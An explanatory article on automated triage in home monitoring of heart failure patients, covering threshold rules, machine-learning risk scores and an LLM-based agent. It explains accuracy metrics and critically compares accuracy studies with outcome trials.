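# AI triage and alerts in remote patient monitoring: accuracy studies, outcome trials and the gap between them

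## How remote monitoring and automated triage work

Remote monitoring means collecting a patient's measurements or symptom reports at home and sending them to a care team. The equipment is mostly ordinary, such as a scale, a blood pressure cuff or a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Nurses and doctors hope to use the readings to notice that a patient is getting worse while they can still treat the problem at home. But a programme with a thousand patients, each sending several readings a day, receives more readings than its staff can study, and nearly all come from people who are no worse than the day before. Many programmes therefore use software for part of the triage, which means sorting incoming readings or patients by how urgently someone must act.

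Heart failure dominates research on the subject. In this chronic condition, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, or can do so only at raised pressure. More than 64 million people have it, according to Mutirangura, Patel and colleagues (2025) in *Application of Telemedicine in the Management of Cardiovascular Diseases*, and hospital stays account for most of health systems' spending on it. Abreu, Seringa and Magalhaes (2025) put the yearly economic burden at about $108 billion in *Machine learning methods, applications and economic analysis to predict heart failure hospitalisation*. In Germany, about 1,250 people a day enter hospital with decompensation, a worsening that the body can no longer make up for. It has been the country's leading single diagnosis for admission since 2005, as Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues (2024) report in *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart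 Failure*. These frequent admissions help researchers, because trials that use admissions as an outcome need enough of them to occur.

Heart failure also tends to worsen over days or weeks. As it does, the kidneys retain salt and water, and fluid collects in the legs and lungs. Each litre adds a kilogram, which a bathroom scale can detect. Weight climbs gradually over the month before a heart failure admission and rises further in the final week, according to *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*. Pressure inside the heart can start rising several weeks before any symptom, although Mutirangura and colleagues caution that weight gain and swelling are late signs. The lead time, the time between an alert and the event it warns of, can therefore be long enough to act. Most of these patients already take diuretics, tablets that make the kidneys pass more salt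 and water, and can take a larger dose at home the same day.

### One reading, from the scale to the hospital

A hypothetical patient, a 74-year-old woman, left hospital a month ago after an episode of heart failure. Each morning before breakfast, she weighs herself and measures her blood pressure with an arm cuff and her oxygen saturation with a finger sensor. Between Monday and Thursday, her weight rises from 71.0 kg to 73.4 kg and her oxygen saturation falls from 95% to 92%, but her blood pressure does not change.

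Remote monitoring depends on the patient taking the measurement, and many patients do so irregularly. Cuba Gyllensten, Bonomi and colleagues (2016), in *Early Indication of Decompensated Heart Failure in Patients on Home-Telemonitoring*, followed 91 patients in Germany and Spain for an average of ten months and recorded 24 admissions for heart failure. Before nine of those admissions, the system received fewer than three weights a week. The weights it receives may also be wrong. Scales that transmit their own readings can be costly, and not all patients like them, so some programmes have people type the number into a telephone keypad. Because of doubts about such figures, *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure* applied fraud-detection methods to data from a randomised trial.

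A scale sends the patient's weight over Bluetooth to a phone, which passes it to a secure server. *Implementation of a Heart Failure Telemonitoring System in Home Care Nursing* describes a system like this, in which patients also answered yes-or-no questions about chest pain and trouble breathing at night.

Software on the server carries out the triage. Here it applies a threshold rule, which triggers an alert when a reading crosses a fixed cutoff, in this case a gain of more than 2 kg in three days. She has gained 2.4 kg, so the software issues an alert, a message that tells a clinician or patient that a reading or risk score needs attention. Programmes route alerts differently. In the home-nursing system, an administrator saw the alert on a dashboard and forwarded it to the phone of a nurse whom a coordinator had picked. *Real-World Impact of Remote Patient Management on Care Consumption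 and Care Time* evaluated a Dutch hospital's programme in which the alert prompted the patient to ring a specialist nurse.

The nurse looks at the past month's weights and asks the woman whether she has been short of breath at night, has swollen ankles or has skipped any tablets. A few days of heavy meals also add weight, and Heart Failure Matters' *Rapid weight gain*, a page for patients from the European Society of Cardiology, tells them to consider the pattern of the gain and their recent lifestyle. The woman says she has needed an extra pillow to breathe comfortably in bed, and the nurse judges that the gain is fluid.

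An agreed response pathway sets out who reads an alert, how quickly, and what treatment they may give. Germany made remote monitoring a standard service for certain heart failure patients, and Spethmann and colleagues describe its fixed rules. The monitoring centre must evaluate data at least five days a week, process an alert within 24 hours and tell the patient's own physician within 48 hours if treatment needs to change. In some programmes reviewed in *Posthospitalization Follow-Up of Patients With Heart Failure Using eHealth Solutions*, nurses may adjust the diuretic dose by protocol when decompensation looks mild or moderate, and they send patients with severe signs to emergency care.

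The same alert can lead to different care. *Benefits of Interventional Telemonitoring on Survival and Unplanned Hospitalization in Patients* compared two groups of French patients whose weight and symptoms triggered alerts under the same rules. In one group, a nurse phoned the patient and asked them to consult a general practitioner. In the other, the nurse contacted the cardiology team, which organised an urgent consultation that usually ended with a change of treatment.

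A newer design removes the clinician from daily decisions. Hodson (2026), in *FDA Approves New Capabilities for Abbott's CardioMEMS HF System*, reported in October that the US regulator had approved new software for a pressure sensor that doctors implant in the artery to the lungs. Clinicians write a plan of medication changes in advance, and the software can send the instructions directly to the patient's phone when the pressure changes. Abbott planned to release the software before the end of the year.

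Suppose a cardiologist doubles the woman's diuretic dose for three days. She passes the extra fluid, her weight returns to 71 kg and she stays out of hospital. The monitoring, alert and treatment are all meant to prevent a hospital admission, but nobody can tell from one patient whether they did, because she might have stayed out of hospital anyway.

### Three kinds of automated triage

Threshold rules check one or a few measurements and return a yes or a no. The trial protocol *The Novel Data Collection and Analytics Tools for Remote Patient Monitoring* lists typical defaults: a weight gain of more than 3 lb (1.4 kg) in a day or 5 lb (2.3 kg) in three days, and a systolic blood pressure (the upper number) above 200 mmHg, above 180 on three consecutive days, or below 80. Clinicians in that trial can change the cutoffs for each patient. Such rules have the advantage that anyone can see why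 they fired, but the evidence for the cutoffs is weak. *The role of non-invasive devices for the telemonitoring of heart failure patients* attributes the common figure of 2 kg in 48 hours more to consensus than to clear clinical evidence, and *Perceived symptoms as the primary indicators for 30-day heart failure readmission* makes a similar point about teaching patients to weigh themselves daily.

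A risk score combines several measurements into a number that estimates a patient's chance of deteriorating within a set period. Machine learning derives the formula for the score from the records of earlier patients. Simple statistical methods fall between rules and scores. One compares a patient's average weight over recent days with the average over a longer period, so that a single odd reading matters less.

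Hinrichs, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation in patients*, built such a score from the daily data of 570 people. It estimates the risk of an unplanned heart failure admission in the next seven days. The candidate inputs were weight, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, features of an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and the patient's rating of their own well-being from one to five. The researchers added any recent discharge after heart failure and an estimate of the patient's chance of dying within a year, based on examinations at the start. That estimate was the most influential input, so a good part of the score reflects how ill someone was to begin with. The typical score also rose over the three weeks before an admission.

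Programmes often turn a score into a few levels, each with its own action. *Follow‐Up of Left‐Ventricular Assist Device Patients With Telemonitoring* describes a French web application that sorts patients with implanted heart pumps into green (carry on as usual), orange (arrange a consultation) and red (contact the patient at once). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues (2025) describe a similar scheme for pacemaker and defibrillator data, in which staff read only the transmissions the software labels "caution" or "critical".

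Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can use the patient's written record as well as the reading. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, an agent that uses 21 software tools to fetch diagnoses, medications, earlier readings and clinical notes, and outputs one of four urgency levels with its reasoning. For the woman who gained 2.4 kg, an agent could find a note that her doctor had halved her diuretic dose the week before. A weight rule can't use that fact, and a risk score can use it only if its designers made it an input.

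### Measuring accuracy

An accuracy study compares a system's classifications with a reference standard, meaning the answers treated as correct, without changing patients' care. Hinrichs and colleagues used later admissions as the reference standard, while Kim and colleagues used the majority vote of three clinicians.

Suppose that a system runs through 1,000 two-week periods of monitoring, and that ten of them end in an admission for heart failure. These invented numbers show how its alerts might fall:

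| | Admission | No admission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alert | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of events that triggered an alert, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of uneventful periods without an alert, here 891 of 990, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were followed by an event, here 8 of 107, or about 7%. If a nurse phoned the patient after every alert, 99 of the 107 calls would go to people who were not heading for hospital.

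The positive predictive value is low because admissions are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 periods ended in an admission, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 67%. A clinic with healthier patients can therefore learn little about its own workload from a predictive value measured in very sick patients.

Real weight rules have done worse than the invented system. Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues tested the guideline rule, which gives an alert when a patient gains more than 2 kg in three days. In their very small sample, it caught two of the 15 admissions with enough weights beforehand, a sensitivity of 13%. Its specificity was 87% and its positive predictive value was 0.9%, and overall it did no better than chance. Neither stricter nor looser cutoffs solved the problem. A rule of more than 2 lb in a day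 caught 67% of admissions but gave false alerts in 44% of the uneventful periods.

Because every cutoff trades sensitivity against specificity, researchers often summarise a score's performance across all cutoffs with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with an event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hinrichs and colleagues tested their machine-learning score on 195 patients not used to train it and found an AUC of 0.855, compared with 0.727 for an older set of rules on the same data.

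That is a clear improvement in ranking, but it still leaves a great many false alarms because only 0.7% of the days in that test fell within a week before an admission. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.061 for the new score and 0.018 for the rules.

### Measuring outcomes

An outcome trial compares deaths, admissions or health status between patients managed with and without the system. The best trials assign patients to the two groups randomly, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. A later difference larger than chance would explain is evidence that the system caused it.

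Absolute risk is the share of a group that has the event, and relative risk is one group's share divided by the other's. For example, TIM-HF2 was a German trial of remote monitoring with 1,538 heart failure patients. Spethmann and colleagues report that for every 100 patients followed for a year, 7.9 died with remote monitoring and 11.3 with usual care. The absolute difference is 3.4 deaths, and the relative reduction is about 30%. Readers need both figures because the same 30% reduction would prevent only three deaths per 1,000 patients whose yearly risk of death was 1%.

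A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur in two groups over time, among patients who have not yet had one. In TIM-HF2, the hazard ratio for death was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.96. A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. The monitoring may therefore have lowered the death rate by anywhere from 4% to 50%.

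Hinrichs and colleagues took their readings from this same trial, so the two kinds of evidence are easy to compare. During TIM-HF2, the older rules ranked patients' data by priority, and nurses and physicians then reviewed everyone's data and intervened where they saw a need. The lower death rate reflects that whole sequence, from measuring patients' weight to changing their treatment, and the trial could not isolate the effect of the ranking. The machine-learning score came years later, and nobody treated a patient because of it. Its AUC measures only the triage step, on readings that had already reached the server. The staff's work also affected the reference standard. Where they prevented an admission, the days before it count as uneventful, so a score that correctly rose on those days counts as wrong.

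Hinrichs and colleagues call for a prospective study of how reviewing only a preselected part of the data would affect deaths and illness. An assessment of any system that triages patients at home needs to establish which steps, from weighing the patient to hospital admission, have been tested in an accuracy study and which in an outcome trial.

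## What retrospective accuracy studies have measured

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues published their comparison of the Sentinel agent with clinicians' votes. They work for AnsibleHealth, the US company that built the agent and monitors people with chronic illnesses at home.

### The Sentinel study

The researchers used 500 readings that 340 patients had sent within 24 hours on a weekday. Of these, 228 came from blood pressure cuffs, 195 from finger sensors and 77 from scales. The patients were 70 years old on average, about a third had heart failure, and half had at least 19 diagnoses on record.

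Sentinel ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. It chose which of its 21 tools to use for each reading, although it used five of them every time. It made about ten tool calls for a typical reading and 14 for one it classed as an emergency. The tools returned only data that existed when the patient took the reading, so Sentinel had no information about what happened next.

It then chose one of four levels. "Emergency" meant someone should contact the patient within an hour, "urgent" meant within 24 hours, and "monitor" meant someone should review the reading within 14 days. The lowest level called for no action. Kim and colleagues call the top two levels actionable.

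Three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded the same readings on the same scale without seeing Sentinel's answers. Three of the six graded each reading, and the level that at least two chose counted as correct. The researchers left the 33 readings on which all three chose different levels out of the accuracy figures, so 467 remained.

A majority of the clinicians rated 24 readings as emergencies, and Sentinel rated 23 of those as emergencies too. It put 92 of the 104 actionable readings in the top two levels, a sensitivity of 88.5%, and 311 of the other 363 in lower levels, a specificity of 85.7%. It was less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring levels, matching the majority's exact level on 69% of all readings and on only 45 of the 80 that the majority called urgent. It rated 105 readings higher than the majority did and 38 lower. Of the 56 readings that Sentinel rated as emergencies,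 the majority agreed on only 23.

Kim and colleagues ran two rule-based systems on the same readings. One used fixed thresholds, taken from clinical guidelines and an early-warning score for hospital patients. The other compared each reading with the patient's readings from the previous 30 days.

| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Patient's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable readings flagged, of 104 | 92 (88.5%) | 102 (98.1%) | 19 (18.3%) |
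| Other readings not flagged, of 363 | 311 (85.7%) | 215 (59.2%) | 341 (93.9%) |
| False alerts | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.9% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

The fixed thresholds were more sensitive than Sentinel. They flagged all 24 emergencies, though only as urgent, and produced nearly three times as many false alerts. The baseline system missed most actionable readings because it compared patients with their own past, so blood pressure that was always dangerously high looked normal.

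The specificity of the fixed thresholds was also easy to exceed, because the system combined more than 20 cutoffs and raised an urgent alert if a reading crossed any of them. One was a systolic blood pressure above 140, which is common in older people with hypertension. The trial protocol described earlier sets its default for a single reading at 200. A programme with cutoffs like the protocol's would send far fewer false alerts than the system Sentinel was compared with, although it would probably also miss more urgent cases.

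### Clinicians' votes as the right answer

All three clinicians chose the same level for only 214 of the 500 readings, or 42.8%. Pairs of clinicians agreed 59.7% of the time on average. When each clinician regraded 20 readings, they repeated their earlier answer 76% of the time on average, and one physician did so only 55% of the time. One clinician called 0.8% of readings emergencies, and another called 16% emergencies. A majority vote among three such graders therefore depends a good deal on which three grade the reading.

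Sentinel's ratings matched those of individual clinicians 62.1% of the time, slightly more often than the clinicians' ratings matched each other. That is about as well as any grader could be expected to do against this panel, but the agreement rate doesn't show whose rating was right when they differed. Leaving out the 33 readings for which the three clinicians each chose a different level also removed some of the hardest ones. In an analysis that kept all 500 readings and treated the highest level chosen by any of the three clinicians as correct, Sentinel's sensitivity for actionable readings fell to 80%.

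The sensitivity for emergencies is based on only 24 cases, 23 of which were found, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to nearly 100%. Some patients contributed several readings, which makes the data less informative than readings from 500 separate patients would be.

Kim and colleagues then compared Sentinel with each clinician individually. For each clinician, they used only the readings on which the other two agreed, and treated that shared answer as correct. By this measure the clinicians recognised 24 of 40 emergencies (60%) and Sentinel recognised 39 (97.5%). The 40 emergencies come from the same 24 readings, some counted more than once. A reading counts three times if all three clinicians called it an emergency, and once, as a miss for the third clinician, if only two did. The totals imply that eight of the 24 emergencies were unanimous and that one clinician rated each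 of the other 16 as less than an emergency.

One nurse practitioner accounted for seven of the clinicians' 16 misses. Kim and colleagues write that Sentinel also beat every clinician on actionable readings, but in their table the same nurse practitioner caught 20 of 21 and Sentinel caught 19 of those 21.

The clinicians and Sentinel also did different tasks. The clinicians looked at a ready-made summary, and their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. Sentinel gathered the data itself and took a median of 94.5 seconds. Kim and colleagues accept that this difference could explain part of the gap. People grading 330 readings for a study may also look less closely than a nurse who is responsible for the patient.

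At least some of the majority votes look wrong. An 87-year-old woman sent in a weight of 72.05 kg, and the majority saw no issue. Sentinel rated the reading urgent, citing her discharge from hospital the day before and a gain of more than 5 kg in about two days. Two physicians later reviewed the case, and one rated it urgent and the other an emergency.

Those two physicians examined all 17 readings that Sentinel had placed at least two levels above the majority. Working separately, one agreed with the majority in two cases and the other in one. After discussion, they agreed with it in none. The physicians could read Sentinel's reasoning before they decided, which weakens this support for Sentinel. In six of the 17 cases they settled on a level above the majority's but below Sentinel's, and Kim and colleagues count these in Sentinel's favour too. Nobody reviewed the 38 readings that Sentinel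 had rated lower than the majority, so the review could only improve Sentinel's results.

AnsibleHealth paid for the study, supplied all the patients and employs the six clinicians, who are also co-authors. They graded without seeing Sentinel's answers, which protects against the most direct kind of bias. The data and the system are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Kim and colleagues state that they have not shown any effect on admissions, emergency visits or deaths, and they plan a comparison with historical controls.

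### What the same accuracy would mean elsewhere

The clinicians' majority judged 22% of the readings actionable, which is a very high share for routine home monitoring. If only 2% of another programme's 10,000 readings were actionable, Sentinel would catch 177 of those 200 and raise 1,404 false alerts at the same sensitivity and specificity. Its positive predictive value would drop from 64% to about 11%, and staff would deal with about eight false alerts for each correct one. The specificity might be better in healthier patients, who have fewer borderline readings, but nobody has measured this.

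The share of readings rated actionable may vary a lot even within AnsibleHealth. Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel's consistency by running it five times on 100 readings drawn at random from the company's database. It chose the same level all five times for 83 of them. It rated about 10% of this sample actionable, compared with 33% of the main sample. The random sample contained more weights and fewer blood pressures, which may account for some of the difference.

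Kim and colleagues estimate that triaging 1,000 readings a day would cost about $124,000 a year in model fees, at $0.34 per reading. This excludes the cost of the staff who would respond. At the rate in the main sample, Sentinel would send those staff about 330 readings a day to handle within 24 hours.

### Later admissions as the right answer

A hospital admission is a much more objective measure than an opinion about a reading, and it matters to the patient. But researchers have to decide how far ahead of an admission an alert can come and still count as a correct warning, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

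*Continuous Wearable Monitoring Analytics Predict Heart Failure Hospitalization* (Stehlik, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2020) reported an early example, the LINK-HF study. The study followed 100 patients, 98 of them men, for up to three months after a heart failure admission to one of four US veterans' hospitals. Each patient wore a chest patch that recorded the heart's electrical activity, breathing and movement. The software learned the patient's normal pattern during the first three days at home and raised an alert when later data departed from it by a set amount. Clinicians never saw the alerts, so they could not use them to prevent the admissions against which the alerts were checked.

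When the researchers counted any alert in the ten days before a heart failure admission as correct, the software had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%. The median lead time was 6.5 days. The sensitivity rose to 88% when they used a separate window for each admission, set afterwards from the patient's symptoms and records. If they had counted admissions with too little sensor data as misses, the sensitivity would have been 72%.

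These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers scored sensitivity per admission and specificity per day. An admission counted as detected if there was an alert on any day in a ten-day window. Software that raised alerts at random on 15% of days would have about an 80% chance of at least one alert in such a window. Real alerts tend to come in runs, so the patch had fewer independent chances than this calculation assumes. Stehlik and colleagues drew a higher line for chance performance in their graphs to allow for the scoring method. In a further analysis that used no windows, patients with an alert went on to have heart failure admissions at a higher rate than patients without one. The patch therefore probably did detect something, but the 76% sensitivity is poor evidence of how much.

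The study also had no separate validation group, and the researchers chose the length of the learning period only after seeing how much data the patches produced. None of the six sudden cardiac deaths came within ten days of an alert. Stehlik and colleagues guessed that timely treatment could prevent up to half of the admissions the software predicted, and they planned a randomised trial, LINK-HF2, to test what the alerts could achieve.

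Implanted devices can collect similar data without the patient having to wear anything. Some early ones tracked only the electrical resistance of the chest, which falls as fluid builds up. *Invasive and Non-Invasive Remote Patient Monitoring Devices for Heart Failure* gives a sensitivity of 20.7% for that measure in a study of 501 patients. Boston Scientific's HeartLogic index combines chest resistance with heart sounds, breathing, activity and other signals from sensors in certain defibrillators. The company's software computes the index and alerts the care team when it crosses a threshold.

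The main accuracy study of HeartLogic was MultiSENSE. Researchers developed the index on 531 patients and tested it on another 443, according to *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring*. The index detected 70% of heart failure events, which included admissions and outpatient visits for intravenous treatment. It also produced 1.47 unexplained alerts per patient per year, or about four a day for a clinic with 1,000 such patients. The negative predictive value was about 99.98%, but that is mostly because few days come shortly before an event.

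The median lead time in MultiSENSE was 34 days. Stehlik and colleagues point out that, with such a long lead time, the index could be picking out patients who are at higher risk in general, which is less helpful than detecting an episode that has begun. A nurse would want to know which it is doing, because a patient who is accumulating fluid may need a larger diuretic dose this week, whereas one who has been at high risk for months may need no change today.

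HeartLogic's results also change with the reference standard. *Performance of a HeartLogicTM Based Care Path* assessed it in routine practice and counted an alert as correct if the patient was retaining fluid. Sensitivity was 79%, and unexplained alerts fell to 0.23 per patient per year. Fluid retention is much more common than admission, so more alerts have an explanation. Another study of 104 patients counted an alert as meaningful if clinicians acted on it. This standard is partly circular, because an alert counts as correct if it prompts a change of treatment.

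### The TIM-HF3 test

Hinrichs and colleagues built a machine-learning score from TIM-HF2 data and used it to examine how many patients a monitoring centre could safely leave unreviewed on a given day. They simulated a year in which staff reviewed only the patients with the highest scores. An admission counted as detected if staff would have reviewed the patient on at least one of the seven days before it. Reviewing the top third of patients each day detected 95% of heart failure admissions.

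By that definition, a random choice does almost as well. If staff reviewed a randomly chosen third of patients each day, they would see 94% of those later admitted at least once in the week before admission, because each patient has seven chances of being chosen. A rota that covered everyone every three days would reach all of them. The simulation is more convincing when staff only have time to review fewer patients. Reviewing the top tenth detected 81% of admissions, compared with about 71% for the older rules and 52% for a random tenth.

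A German team is now testing the score on new patients in TIM-HF3, whose design is described in Hindricks, Spethmann and colleagues (2026), *An artificial intelligence (AI)-based approach to post-hoc vital signs processing*. The team recruited patients between March 2023 and March 2024 and followed them for 6 to 18 months while they received Germany's standard telemonitoring. They applied the score to the stored data afterwards, so it did not influence care. They want staff to assess only about 30% of all patients on any day, yet still review at least 95% of those admitted for heart failure during the week before their admission.

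Selecting 30% of patients at random each day would reach about 92%. Meeting the goal will therefore show little unless the researchers also report how random selection or a rota performs, or how early in the week the score selects patients. They will also measure how well the score identifies patients for whom the telemedicine staff intervened. This should help with a weakness of the TIM-HF2 data, in which a correct alert looks like a false alarm if staff prevented the admission, but it makes the reference standard depend again on clinicians' judgement. The published design includes no results.

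*Voice-based remote monitoring for the early detection of adverse events* (Riehle, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller part of TIM-HF3 that uses about 25,000 voice recordings from 105 patients to test whether changes in speech alone can reveal congestion in the lungs. An alert counts as correct if an event follows within 30 days, compared with seven days for the main score.

### Counting filtered alerts

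AI's task is easier with implanted heart rhythm monitors. These small devices sit under the skin and send an alert when they detect a pause in the heartbeat or atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Many of the alerts are false. An expert can usually tell from the recording whether the rhythm is really there, so researchers can check the AI's accuracy without waiting for a hospital admission or asking clinicians to judge urgency.

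Filters have done well against this firmer standard. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* cites studies in which filters removed between 41.6% and 72.6% of false alerts and kept at least 95.6% of true ones. In *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, a filter removed 76% of false alerts with a sensitivity of 98.6% and classified none of the critical episodes as normal.

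Studies of filters in clinics have mostly measured workload. Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, used records of 19,320 patients from 140 US clinics. Patients whose monitor had Medtronic's AI filter generated 3.5 alerts a year that technicians dismissed, compared with 8.7 for patients with other monitors, a reduction of 58.5%. The researchers projected that a clinic with 600 patients would save 559 staff hours a year. They calculated this by multiplying the number of alerts by a published estimate of 11.3 minutes each, and did not time anyone's work.

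The patients with and without the filter had different devices, often from different manufacturers, and the analysis did not adjust for how ill they were or why they had a monitor. The reduction was 50% compared with Medtronic's own older models. Two of the authors work for Medtronic. The study counted only dismissed alerts, so it could not show whether the filter had hidden true alerts.

Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, followed the same 445 people in Scotland before and after their hospitals switched on the same filter. The number of alerts staff had to review fell from 4,261 to 2,509 (41%). But the filter hid only 1,007 alerts, so the remaining 745 of the reduction must have had another cause. About 7% of the patients produced more than 90% of the alerts, so a change in a few people could greatly affect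 the total. The dates are also inconsistent, because the paper describes 12 months of follow-up after the filter was switched on in May 2025 but appeared in April 2026.

Alexander and colleagues did not assess clinical outcomes, and they do not report that clinicians checked whether the hidden alerts were false. The time staff saved may well have helped other patients, but nobody followed those patients either.

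### How few studies measure patient outcomes

*Virtual healthcare solutions in heart failure*, a 2023 review, covered 75 studies of AI algorithms for heart failure, most of them (51) on predicting outcomes. Of those 51, 47 included some validation of the algorithm, but most studies in the review used different portions of the same data for training and testing. An algorithm can do well on such a test and still do badly on patients from another hospital.

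The evidence of accuracy is now fairly strong for algorithms that combine data from several sensors in an implant, such as HeartLogic. *Impact of Multisensor CIED-based Heart Failure Monitoring on Mortality, Heart Failure Hospitalizations*, a systematic review from July 2025, concludes that these algorithms reliably identify patients at higher risk of death or admission. In its pooled results, patients whose care was guided by the alerts also had fewer heart failure admissions, but the review cautions that randomised trials had not confirmed this.

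In *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (2025) screened 930 records and found 11 randomised trials up to November 2024. Five reported an improvement in clinical events, and none measured patients' own reports of their health. Most tested AI on scans or on electrocardiograms taken in clinics and hospitals. Only one resembled remote monitoring. It used a handheld device to check for atrial fibrillation in patients who had undergone a procedure to treat it.

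*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review that covered general medicine. It included non-randomised studies if clinicians received the AI's output during care and the study had a comparator. The search ran to the end of May 2026 and found nine studies, six of them randomised. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. The review focused on hospitals and clinics, so it cannot show how many such studies exist for patients at home. None of the nine tested the triage of home readings.

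## Why accurate triage may leave outcomes unchanged

An alert prevents a hospital admission only if the patient was heading for hospital, the care team did not already know, someone treats the patient in time and the treatment works. Accuracy studies mostly measure how many of the patients heading for hospital the software flags. The later steps each lose some patients, and a formula shows how the losses add up:

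Admissions prevented = admissions expected × share flagged × share not already being acted on × share treated in time × share that treatment prevents − admissions caused by false alerts

Each share applies to the patients left after the previous step. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a programme has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would enter hospital in a year without the software.

| Step | Share | Admissions |
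|---|---|---|
| Expected without the software | | 200 |
| Flagged | 80% | 160 |
| Not already being acted on | 50% | 80 |
| Treated in time | 60% | 48 |
| Prevented by treatment | 25% | 12 |

If false alerts do no harm, the programme has 188 admissions instead of 200, a relative reduction of 6%. Software that flagged 95% of the admissions would prevent about 14, and software that flagged all 200 would prevent only 15. Treating 90% of flagged patients in time, with the original software, would prevent 18. The assumption that 60% receive treatment in time may be too high. The American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* reports that in a 2026 heart failure trial only 31% of first alerts led to treatment within 14 days.

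Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) derive the core of this argument in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*. The most events that alerts could prevent is the number of true positives, the events that the software would have flagged in past records, because alerts cannot prevent events they miss. The paper defines a risk ratio, ρ, as a patient's risk with the alert and its treatment divided by the risk without them. If ρ is the same for everyone, the number of events prevented is (1 − ρ) × true positives. In the example, the last three shares multiply to 7.5%, so ρ is 0.925 and the alerts prevent 12 of the 160 admissions flagged.

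Two systems with the same sensitivity can differ greatly in how much they benefit patients. Suppose each finds 100 of 200 patients in danger, but one finds mostly people who are too ill for the treatment to help, and the other finds mostly people who would respond. The best justification for choosing software by its sensitivity assumes that the fraction of true positives in which an event is prevented is the same for every system. The software with more true positives would then always prevent more events, even if nobody knew what that fraction was.

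### From a test result to a patient's health

In 1991 Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury proposed a six-level scale for evaluating medical imaging. The levels cover the technical quality of the images, their diagnostic accuracy, their effect on the doctor's diagnosis, their effect on the choice of treatment, their effect on the patient's health, and the costs and benefits for society. A test can do well at one level and make no difference at the next.

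*Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes trials in which an additional or faster test did not change treatment. In one, some patients with lung cancer had a PET scan before surgeons decided whether to operate. The scans identified people whose cancer had spread too far for surgery to cure, but surgeons still preferred to confirm the result by operating, so the scans did not reduce the number of patients who had their chest opened. In another, a faster laboratory test for the cause of chest infections did not lead to earlier treatment, because doctors still waited for the slower bacterial results.

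Speed did help in a third trial, of patients who developed pneumonia while on a ventilator. A rapid test identified effective antibiotics 2.8 days sooner on average, and the patients had fewer days of fever and spent less time on the ventilator. Much of the benefit seems to have come from doctors' willingness to act on the result. In remote monitoring, a nurse who doubts a new risk score may wait for the next morning's weight before phoning the patient, and so lose the extra day of warning the score provided.

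*Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules*, published in 2017, found that these rules improved the process of care for some conditions and improved patients' health in a few cases. The review included only a small number of studies, many of them at high or unclear risk of bias.

### Patients the team already knows about

An alert adds little if the patient has already phoned the clinic or a nurse has already arranged a larger diuretic dose, but an accuracy study will usually still count the alert as a success.

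Researchers have examined this problem most closely in hospitals, with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested a widely used model from Epic, an electronic health records company, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, the model's accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but only 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. The researchers think some of the model's inputs reflected the doctors' own suspicions.

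Newer models have done better at detecting sepsis before clinicians suspect it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, from February 2026, tested Epic's second version at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers compared its predictions with the first signs that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, the AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also found little or no loss of accuracy when it used only predictions from before doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. Software can therefore detect sepsis in some patients before their doctors do, but researchers have to test whether it does.

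Studies of home monitoring could make the same check by discarding any alert that comes after the patient's first call or a change of medication. This check is especially important for Sentinel because it uses the staff's records. Kim and colleagues report that it looked up details of phone calls for 249 of the 500 readings and clinical notes for 270. If a nurse recorded a worry about a patient's breathing the day before, Sentinel may rightly rate the next reading urgent, but the nurse already knows about the problem.

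### High risk and treatable risk

The patients with the highest risk scores are not always the ones a programme can help. The sickest people with heart failure may end up in hospital even if a nurse adjusts their tablets. Someone less ill who has run out of diuretics may need only a phone call and a prescription.

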